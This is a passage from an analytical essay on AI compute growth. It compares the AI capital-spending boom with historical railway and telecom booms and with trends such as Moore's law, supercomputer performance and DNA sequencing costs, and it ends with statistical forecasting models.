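METR's study of Anthropic has the same limitation, because the company's compute was still growing. METR's overall estimate of the acceleration, 1.3× to 3×, is also less precise than the benchmark result alone. According to Infobae, most of the evidence METR considered most useful isn't in the public report because Anthropic removed it. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR isn't confident in its conclusion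 that no major bottleneck is near, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

### Two experiments that could settle it

To test whether new methods save more compute in larger runs, a developer could train models with its 2022 and 2026 recipes at 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, then compare how much compute each recipe needs for the same results. If the newer recipe saved 10× in the smallest runs and 60× in the largest, its advantage would grow with scale, whereas a 10× saving at every size would show no such growth. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilization, the eight runs would cost about $31 million, about 6 percent of the cost of training Grok 4. Tuning each recipe at each size would add to that. To find out which changes depend on scale, the developer would also need to swap the data and the algorithms separately and include post-training.

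The other experiment would limit the compute available for research. A developer could randomly assign similar researchers to groups, give them all the same AI assistants, and let some groups use only a quarter as many chips for experiments. If those groups' recipes were nearly as good as the others' after several months, slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress only slightly. If they were much worse, Whitfill and colleagues' assumption would look more realistic. The developer would have to test all the recipes in equally large runs, because a group with few chips might choose methods that work well only in small runs.

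## What happened in earlier investment booms

After earlier technology booms, investment usually fell for years while use of the technology kept growing. British railways in the 1840s and telecommunications around 2000 are the clearest examples. The BIS also compares AI with the electrification boom of the late 1920s, and some analysts add American railways, but there is less evidence on those two cases.

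### British railways in the 1840s

British railway investment grew almost ninefold in three years, or 2.1× a year, and then fell by more than three quarters. The table uses figures from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), a history of the boom by a mathematician at the University of Minnesota.

| Year | Investment | Share of GDP | Miles in service | Revenue per mile |
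|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | 2,148 | £2,328 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 | £2,499 |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 3,036 | £2,470 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 5,345 | £1,833 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 6,621 | £1,918 |
| 1852 | £9.7 million | 1.7% | 7,336 | £2,045 |
| 1856 | £9.0 million | 1.2% | 8,707 | £2,527 |

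Almost all the money came from private individuals, among them Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Most of these investors were new to the stock market, and existing railways had done well. Charlotte Brontë held shares in the York & North Midland, which paid a 10 percent dividend for some years. Its £50 shares once reached £120 but had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849.

Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to make landowners sell. Parliament approved 805 miles of new line in 1844 and 4,538 miles in 1846, when only 3,036 miles were in service. Builders usually started a line about a year after approval and took several more years to finish it, so spending kept rising after approvals peaked.

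Railway revenue per mile held up until 1846, but by 1848, as new lines opened, it had fallen 27 percent below its 1845 level. Odlyzko argues that investors already had enough information during the boom to see that demand would be too low. Companies still finished many of the lines, because a small return on the money they had already spent was better than none. In 1850, when share prices were near their lowest of the decade, companies invested as much as they had in 1845.

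By 1852, railway investment was 78 percent below its peak, and it stayed below £13 million a year through 1860. Railway revenue kept growing, from £8.4 million in 1847 to £15.0 million in 1852 and £26.4 million in 1860, but revenue per mile did not return to its 1845 level until 1856. Britain had gained a national rail network, but in 1855 the *Economist* still called the railways "great failures" commercially.

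### American railways and electrification

American railway building came in several waves. The Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox estimates in a 2025 article on the website Advisor Perspectives that railway investment approached 6 percent of GDP near the start of the 1870s and averaged 2.4 percent over the 1870s and 1880s. It fell to 0.3 percent in the depression after the financial crisis of 1893. Governments helped finance American railways, unlike British ones.

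A financial crisis in 1873 ended the first of these waves. It began when Jay Cooke & Company, the bank financing the Northern Pacific Railway, failed. Railway building later recovered, and the network roughly tripled between 1870 and 1890. The fall after 1893 lasted longer. Investment eventually became steadier but remained lower relative to GDP than in the boom years.

Electrification is the weakest of the four cases. In the 1920s, American holding companies bought local power companies with money raised from bonds and shares, and some of the largest holding companies collapsed after the crash of 1929. But the Depression hit every industry, so a fall in power investment after 1929 is poor evidence that utilities had built too much. Electricity use dipped, then passed its 1929 level within a few years. The BIS's chart shows investment relative to its low point before each boom, so it doesn't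 give a share of GDP to compare with the other cases.

### Telecommunications and the traffic error

Investment in US communications equipment rose from about $62 billion in 1996 to more than $135 billion in 2000 after adjusting for inflation, or only about 1.2× a year. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing telecoms with AI, takes these figures from a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. A 1996 law had opened local telephone markets to competition, and new companies borrowed heavily to build networks. Telecom companies' share of new high-yield bonds, which risky borrowers issue, rose from about 15 percent in 1997 to nearly half in 2000. Equipment makers also lent their customers money. Lucent alone committed about $8.1 billion.

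Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Over a year, that would multiply traffic by

2^(365 ÷ 100) ≈ 12.6

*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) found that traffic grew nearly that fast in 1995 and 1996 but only about doubled each year in the years before and after.

| December | Traffic on US internet backbones (terabytes a month) | Growth |
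|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9× in a year |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0× in a year |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 9.6× a year for two years |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 1.7–2.7× in a year |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | about 2× in a year |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | about 2× in a year |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | about 2× in a year |

The difference was enormous for anyone planning a network. A company that expected traffic to grow 12.6× a year would build for 158 times as much traffic two years later. If traffic doubled each year instead, it would be only four times as high, and the company would use about 2.5 percent of its network. (After three years, the 100-day claim implies growth of about 2,000×. *The Capex Cycle* gives a billionfold, which is a good reason to treat its other calculations with care.)

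The claim grew out of a narrower one by executives at UUNet, the internet business of the telecom company WorldCom. Odlyzko explained in a 2010 email to a mailing list for network operators that they had mostly been talking about their own network's capacity. Others applied the figure to all internet traffic. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecom regulator, who wrote that in 1999 data traffic was doubling every 90 days.

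Few people could check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. CAIDA's *what happened instead of measurement* notes that good data ended in 1995, when the government-funded backbone closed, and that private providers wouldn't release theirs. But simple arithmetic would have shown that the claim was wrong. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of about 150 million American users would have been receiving 5 megabits a second around the clock. Most still had modems that could carry less than a hundredth of that.

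People also believed that users would quickly fill any new capacity. In May 1998, Britain's academic network doubled the capacity of its link to the United States and announced that usage had risen quickly. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the records and found that traffic had grown by less than a third. On ordinary weekdays, the share of the link's capacity in use fell from nearly 60 percent to about 35 percent.

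Coffman and Odlyzko found that traffic was still roughly doubling each year in 2000, so the crash didn't come from a sudden slowdown in use. Investors had realized that there was far more capacity than traffic. Heavy traffic also brought in little money. Internet connections earned less than $25 billion in the United States in 2000, while the whole telephone industry earned about $300 billion.

WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts, went bankrupt in 2002 with $41 billion of debt. Much of the new fiber went unused for years, though later users filled much of it. By some measures, prices for long-distance capacity fell about 90 percent. Gulf Times' *What if the AI boom goes into reverse* puts the fall in all US technology investment at 18.6 percent over two years, compared with 5 percent after the technology booms of the 1960s. Investment by telecom companies probably fell by more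 than 18.6 percent.

### AI's share of GDP

*The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok 2026) reports that analysts expect hyperscalers to spend about 3 percent of US GDP every year from 2027 to 2029. Hyperscalers spent 0.3 percent in 2019 and 1.4 percent in 2025.

| Boom | Peak | Share of GDP | Growth of investment | Fall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | 7.3% | 2.1× a year, 1844–1847 | 78% in five years |
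| American railways | Early 1870s | Nearly 6% | No comparable figure | To 0.3% of GDP after 1893 |
| Electrification | Late 1920s | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Part of the Depression |
| US telecoms | 2000 | 1.2% | 1.2× a year, 1996–2000 (equipment) | 18.6% in two years (all technology) |
| AI hyperscalers | 2027–2029 (forecast) | About 3% | 1.7× a year, 2024–2026 | |

The telecom and AI shares of GDP are the easiest to compare, because both divide companies' capital spending by modern US GDP. But the AI total includes some hyperscaler spending abroad and on things other than AI, and it leaves out smaller builders. The railway shares depend on modern estimates of nineteenth-century GDP.

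Telecoms were only part of the 1990s technology boom, since other companies were also buying computers and software. Fox found that US investment in all information-processing equipment and software peaked at 4.6 percent of GDP at the end of 2000 and was 4.4 percent in the second quarter of 2025. So although AI spending had passed the telecom peak in 2025, technology investment as a whole had not clearly passed its 2000 peak.

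Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, stresses how fast the share is changing. Between 2025 and 2027, it should rise by about 0.85 percentage points a year, compared with 0.15 for telecoms and 0.5 for US housing during the fastest part of its boom in the 2000s. British railway investment rose much faster, by 2.1 points a year.

He warns that AI spending could fall about as fast as it rose, which would take it from 3.1 percent of GDP back to 1.4 percent in two years. In earlier booms, investment rose and fell at only roughly similar speeds. British railway investment fell by about 1.4 percentage points a year in the four years after its peak, more slowly than it had risen. Housing investment fell by about 1.1 points a year from early 2006 to the end of 2008, twice as fast as it had risen.

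The analysts' forecast implies a slowdown even without a bust. If spending stays at 3 percent of GDP, it can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows 5 percent a year, including inflation, and performance per dollar improves 49 percent a year, the capacity that hyperscalers add would grow about 1.6× a year (1.05 × 1.49), well below the recent 2.5×. But analysts may be too cautious. In May, they expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend $870 billion in 2027, while Slok's figure of 3.1 percent of GDP comes to about $1 trillion.

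### How AI differs

Chips lose their value much faster than railways or fiber. Americans still use some railway infrastructure from 1873 and fiber from the late 1990s, whereas Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. Owners of unused fiber could wait for demand to catch up, but owners of unused chips would lose most of their money if they waited that long. But a surplus of chips would also disappear sooner. Developers that still had paying customers would need new chips within a few years, so orders might recover faster than railway building did. Data center buildings and power connections last longer, and a later owner could fill them with new chips.

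Chips also improve quickly, which would soften the effect of a bust on compute. If AI spending fell as British railway investment did after 1847, but each dollar bought 49 percent more computing capacity every year, the amount of capacity bought each year would shrink by less than spending, if it shrank at all.

| Years after the peak | Spending compared with the peak year | Capacity added compared with the peak year |
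|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 112% |
| 2 | 56% | 125% |
| 3 | 30% | 99% |
| 4 | 23% | 111% |
| 5 | 22% | 162% |

For four years, companies would add roughly as much capacity each year as they did at the peak, or less if chip makers delayed new generations.

The most common reason to expect a better outcome this time is that hyperscalers have large, profitable businesses besides AI, while many telecom companies borrowed against revenue they never earned. The hyperscalers' profits make bankruptcy less likely, but they don't guarantee that investment will continue. Established British railways were profitable too, and their dividends helped attract money to lines that earned much less.

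Low debt wouldn't guarantee that investment holds up. British railways raised their money mainly from shareholders, yet investment still fell by more than three quarters. Debt matters more for how far the losses spread. AI now accounts for nearly half of new investment-grade bonds, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*. Lenders consider the borrowers behind these bonds fairly safe, unlike those that issued high-yield bonds in the telecom boom. The specialist cloud providers are most like the telecom companies, because they borrow to buy chips and depend on a few customers. One of them, CoreWeave, got about 71 percent of its revenue from Microsoft in the second quarter of 2025.

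AI chips are in heavy use and their rental prices have risen, whereas telecom companies had far more fiber than they could use. But heavy use now doesn't rule out a surplus later. British railways' revenue per mile was almost at its peak in 1846, when Parliament had already approved far more track than the country could use profitably. The surplus appeared only when the lines opened.

AI investment is also more concentrated. Four companies do much of the building, and each knows a lot about its customers' demand, so they might notice a surplus earlier than hundreds of thousands of investors could. But if just two or three of them decided to spend less, world orders could fall sharply.

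### Booms that people forget

Famous busts are a biased sample, because people remember them better than booms that ended well. Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) describes a British railway boom in the 1830s that was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. Railway investment grew tenfold between 1834 and 1839, to 2 percent of GDP. Share prices collapsed partway through, but within a few years the new lines were doing well. Odlyzko thinks this success helped mislead investors in the 1840s. A third British railway boom, in the 1860s, involved about as much money as the 1840s boom, but Odlyzko found very little written about it.

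Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, tried to avoid this bias by studying 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, whether or not a bubble followed. Some produced bubbles and others, such as the laser and polyester, did not. Four conditions made a bubble more likely:

- uncertainty about how companies would make money from the innovation, and which ones would
- companies whose shares rose and fell with the innovation, known as pure plays
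- a convincing story that led many investors to expect the same future
- many inexperienced investors.

Electric lighting shows how much the last condition can matter. The inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland in 1879, and wealthy local businessmen financed his company and its rivals. Their shares were rarely traded, and no bubble formed. In London, small investors could easily buy shares in electrical companies, including one that sold Brush's system. They put £7 million into such companies in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May, the value of the company selling Brush's system fell by £600,000 in three days.

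AI clearly meets the first condition, since nobody knows how much of the profit will go to chip makers, cloud companies, developers or their customers. It meets the second less well, because the largest builders also sell advertising, software or retail goods. But Goldfarb and Kirsch study share prices, and capital spending can behave differently. Share prices crashed during the railway boom of the 1830s, for example, while investment kept rising.

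A boom alone is also weak evidence that a crash is near. In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann studied stock markets around the world since the start of the twentieth century and found that a crash was only slightly more likely after a boom than at other times. He studied whole national markets, so a boom in a single industry could be riskier. Still, his result suggests that a list of famous busts is a poor basis for estimating the chance of an AI bust.

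### How early the warnings came

In three of these booms, spending kept rising for about two years after the first serious warnings or losses.

| Boom | Early sign of trouble | Peak of investment |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | Financial panics in 1836 and 1837 | 1839 |
| British railways, 1840s | Critics called for a halt in 1845 | 1847 |
| US telecoms | Coffman and Odlyzko reported slower traffic growth in early 1998 | 2000 |

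British railways invested £13.1 million in 1845, when critics called for a halt, and more than three times as much in 1847. Some of the critics were right for the wrong reason. They feared that railway building would drain money from the rest of the economy, but the bigger problem for investors was that the new lines would earn too little. Odlyzko thinks their warnings may even have encouraged more investment.

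In November 2025, BCA Research predicted that the AI boom would end. A similar delay between warning and peak would put the peak in late 2027. Three cases chosen with hindsight can't support a forecast that exact, and the warnings about AI might be wrong. But the cases do show that another year of rising spending would be weak evidence against a bust.

Goldfarb told Maryland Today that bubbles burst when uncertainty clears and the story behind them no longer holds. For British railways, that happened as the new lines opened and revenue per mile fell. Large data centers take about two years to build, so many of the sites that companies ordered in 2025 and 2026 will open in 2027 and 2028. If revenue per gigawatt doesn't fall as those sites fill, the railway comparison will look much weaker.

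## How long rapid technical improvement has lasted elsewhere

Some technologies have improved steadily for half a century, but none of the cases below sustained a rate close to 5× a year. Chip makers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since the 1970s, which is about 1.4× a year. Other fast trends ended because of a physical limit, rising costs or a lack of customers, often with little warning, so a long record of growth doesn't show how much longer the growth will last.

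### Transistors and clock speeds

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for 50 years, a trend known as Moore's law after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted it. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's H100, in 2022, had 80 billion, partly because it is a much larger chip.

Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, also rose for decades. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz in 1978 and its fastest Pentium 4 at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, an increase of about 1.3× a year. The Next Platform (2019) reported that processors rarely ran much above 3.5 gigahertz, whereas the earlier rate of increase would have brought them to about 175 gigahertz by 2019.

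The cause was heat. Leaving out leakage, the power that a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance is the charge it stores per volt. Suppose engineers make a transistor 0.7 times as long and 0.7 times as wide, which halves its area. Its capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 times their old values, and its clock speed rises 1.43×. Power then falls by half (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 ≈ 0.5), so each square millimeter of the chip gives off as much heat as before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

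Dennard scaling broke down between about 2005 and 2007. Transistors had become so small that too much current leaked through them, which kept engineers from lowering the voltage much further. With the voltage fixed, making a transistor's dimensions 30% smaller and its clock speed 43% higher leaves its power unchanged (capacitance × voltage² × frequency = 0.7 × 1² × 1.43 ≈ 1) but halves its area, so heat per square millimeter doubles. Chip makers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processing cores on each chip. But doubling the number of cores usually speeds up a program by less than doubling the clock speed would.

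A forecaster in 2004 would have found no sign in 26 years of clock-speed data that the trend was about to end. There were signs in the chips' current leakage and heat, but only a forecaster who studied how clock speeds were being increased would have noticed them.

### What kept Moore's law going

Moore's law lasted because companies kept putting more work into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling transistor density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their 2017 working paper estimated that research productivity fell about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate, each researcher contributes about half as much progress as one did ten years earlier.

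The industry could afford this because the number of researchers had to grow only about 7 percent a year, and growing sales of computers and phones paid for them. Chip makers also replaced methods that had reached their limits. For example, when they could no longer print fine enough lines in one step with their existing light sources, they brought in machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength.

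The chip industry took more than four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold. The inputs that AI training compute depends on are growing much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5× a year, and at that rate it would grow 18-fold in 2.3 years.

Bloom and colleagues' result is less discouraging for algorithms than it may sound. In the formula for returns to software research, *r* compares the growth of progress with the growth of research effort. For Moore's law, it would be

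*r* = ln 1.41 ÷ ln 1.07 ≈ 5

which is well above most estimates for AI software. So ideas can get harder to find while returns stay high. Moore's law still didn't accelerate, because better chips did little of the research themselves and the number of human researchers grew slowly.

### Supercomputers

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest known supercomputers twice a year since 1993, based on how fast each one solves a large system of linear equations. Their total performance grew from 1.17 teraflops (trillion operations per second) in the first list to 223 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) in June 2013. That is an increase of almost 200,000 times, or 1.84× a year for 20 years. Since then, growth has averaged 1.4× a year. If the old rate had continued, the total would now be about 40 times what it is.

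*The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (2015), by the list's editors Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, separates the growth in performance into more processors per machine and faster processors. Growth slowed at the bottom of the list in 2008, five years before the slowdown showed in the list's total performance.

| Growth a year | Before 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors per new system | 1.29× | 1.07× |
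| Performance per processor | 1.45× | 1.45× |
| Both together | 1.87× | 1.55× |
| Measured growth, slowest system on the list | 1.91× | 1.55× |

Processors kept improving as fast as before, because chip makers added cores, but buyers almost stopped adding processors.

Strohmaier has since given different explanations for this. In 2019, he blamed the end of Dennard scaling. Companies, whose machines fill the lower part of the list, put off purchases when new systems offered less improvement for the money. Government laboratories saved up for a year or two and bought larger machines, which hid the slowdown at the top of the list until 2013. A year later, according to Fulton (2020) in *Top500*, he said a weak economy had made research institutions postpone replacements by at least two years. But growth stayed slow after the economy recovered, so the weak economy can't be the whole explanation.

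Electricity probably mattered too. *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) reports that the highest power draw of any system on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to nearly 18 in 2017. Once a center uses all the power its building can supply, it has to put up a new building or wait for more efficient chips. AI companies have since built much larger computers, so the limit was these buyers' budgets, not how large a computer could be.

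AI is now taking hardware away from the Top500 list. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the list's total performance in November 2026 was 19.57 exaflops, 4.4 percent higher than in June, and that only 27 systems were new, the fewest in the list's history. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) adds that AI companies' purchases have made memory and other components harder to get. AI demand can't explain the original slowdown, which began years before AI used much of the world's hardware. But it shows how a measured trend can weaken because the activity has moved elsewhere. The record of the largest known training runs could mislead in the same way.

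### New methods and missing customers

DNA sequencing sped up when machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel replaced Sanger sequencing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute dates the change at its centers to January 2008. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from around $3 million that month to $750,000 in October, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. That is equivalent to a 6.3-fold fall per year, faster than AI training compute has grown.

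If the cost of sequencing a genome had kept falling at the same rate, it would have been less than a dollar by early 2016, but in 2022 it was still about $500. Most of the savings from the new sequencing method came in its first few years. Over the whole period from 2001 to 2022, the cost fell about 1.8× a year. The switch to reasoning models may be similar, since developers can make it only once.

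Airliners stopped getting faster mainly because passengers wouldn't pay for more speed. The Douglas DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at about 200 miles per hour, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at nearly 600. Most jets still fly at about that speed, because air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it used far more fuel per passenger, and its noise kept it from flying supersonically over most land. Only two airlines bought it. Manufacturers worked on making flights cheaper instead, and air travel continued to grow. AI developers might make a similar choice if larger training runs remained possible but cost more than developers could earn from the better models.

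For many years, the main scenarios of the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, showed yearly solar installations leveling off, but installations kept rising. Subsidies brought in early buyers, larger production made panels cheaper, and lower prices attracted more buyers. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the price of a watt of solar capacity fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, after inflation. Training compute growing 5× a year would increase by the same factor in under five years, while solar's price decline took 57.

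Official forecasts can also be too optimistic. For several decades, US nuclear power cost about three times as much as forecast. Experts have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic, as they were in early predictions about AI compute.

### Why early growth doesn't reveal the limit

Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off near a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve. If a quantity starts at 1, has a ceiling of *L* and grows almost 5× a year at first, its size after *t* years is

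size = *L* ÷ (1 + (*L* − 1) × 5⁻ᵗ)

While the size is far below the ceiling *L*, the formula gives almost exactly 5ᵗ, whatever the value of *L*. The table compares two curves, one with a ceiling ten times as high as the other's.

| Year | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 621 | 625 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 3,030 | 3,115 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 13,514 | 15,385 | 1.14 |
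| 7 | 43,860 | 72,464 | 1.65 |
| 8 | 79,618 | 280,899 | 3.53 |
| 10 | 98,986 | 907,112 | 9.16 |

After six years, the curves differ by only 14 percent. Epoch AI's best estimates of training compute are accurate to within a factor of 3, so an estimate for a single model wouldn't be enough to reliably distinguish the curves before year 8. By then, the lower curve would be at 80 percent of its ceiling. Estimates for many models would help somewhat, but only if their errors weren't all in the same direction.

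A much higher ceiling delays the slowdown very little. If growth is 5× a year, a curve with a ceiling ten times higher reaches its halfway point only 17 months later. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that power supplies would limit the largest training run in 2030 to between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Training compute growing 5× a year would cross that hundredfold range in less than three years. A forecaster can therefore be very uncertain about the physical limit and still give a fairly narrow range of dates for reaching it, if growth doesn't slow down first.

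Real trends don't have to follow a logistic curve. Clock speeds stopped rising much more suddenly than they would have on such a curve, and progress in DNA sequencing sped up when a new method started a new curve. Moore's law can look like one long exponential because new manufacturing methods took over before the old ones leveled off.

### How well trend forecasts have worked

In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several formulas for forecasting how costs fall across many technologies. These included a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. According to *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5 percent for each additional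 year of the forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows steadily. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, both laws predict a 20 percent fall every two years. If production then takes four years to double, Wright's law predicts a 20 percent fall every four years, while the forecast from Moore's law doesn't change. If Wright's law is closer to the truth for AI chips, a long fall in spending would also slow the improvement in their price-performance, and compute would grow less than it would if each dollar kept buying 49 percent more compute every year.

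Farmer and Lafond measured how quickly forecasts get worse as they extend further into the future. They used cost records for 53 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels and computer memory. For each past date, they averaged the previous five yearly changes, projected that rate up to 20 years ahead, and compared the result with what had happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

In their basic model, costs follow the average rate but receive a random shock each year, and later years don't undo the shock. If *K* is the typical size of a shock, *m* the number of yearly changes used and *τ* the number of years ahead, the typical squared error in the logarithm of cost is about

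*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in the estimated average rate. The two are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record extends back, and the second is larger for longer forecasts.

The forecast errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because bad years tended to follow bad years. Farmer and Lafond conclude that sudden breaks in a trend happen, but aren't common or large enough to make forecasting useless. But their sample makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they are. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that hadn't clearly improved over the whole record. Someone forecasting from the middle of a record couldn't have known which ones to drop. Even among the remaining 53, progress over long periods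 tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

### Applying this to growth of 5× a year

Suppose training compute has grown an average of 5× a year over six yearly changes, and the basic formula works for the logarithm of compute as it does for the logarithm of cost. The forecast for the next four years then depends mainly on *K*, which nobody has measured this way for training compute. The table uses the *K* values for hard disks and DNA sequencing, plus a higher value of 1.24. The higher value comes from Farmer and Lafond's finding that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, with their fitted line extended to 5× a year.

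| Size of yearly shocks | *K* | Likely average growth over four years (about a two-thirds chance) | Chance of 2.5× a year or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| As for hard disks | 0.32 | 4.1–6.1× | under 0.1% |
| As for DNA sequencing | 0.83 | 2.9–8.5× | 10% |
| From the fitted line | 1.24 | 2.2–11× | 19% |

Only the first row would justify confidence that growth will continue at close to its current rate, but hard disks are a poor comparison because they improved by only about 1.8× a year. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, improved 2.3× a year over 13 years of data. The last row therefore relies on a relationship that nobody has tested at 5× a year.

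All three rows probably understate the risk of a slowdown. The calculation treats a rise and a fall in the growth rate as equally likely, although training compute has been growing faster than the world's supply of chips and the cash to buy them. Costs can keep falling for decades, as transistor costs did, while the industry grows slowly. But much of the growth in training compute comes from buying more chips and running them longer.

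Supercomputers are the closest comparison, because their performance also grew through more processors and faster ones. The speed of each chip in frontier training runs has grown 1.41× a year since 2018, close to the 1.45× for supercomputers. If runs stopped getting longer and the number of chips grew only 1.07× a year, as it did for supercomputers after 2008, training compute would grow 1.5× a year (1.41 × 1.07). Growth is unlikely to fall that far in the next year or two, because AI companies have much more money than supercomputing centers had and the hyperscalers plan to spend more in 2027. After that, growth depends on whether AI earns enough to pay for more chips, and we can't tell that from how fast training compute grew in the past.
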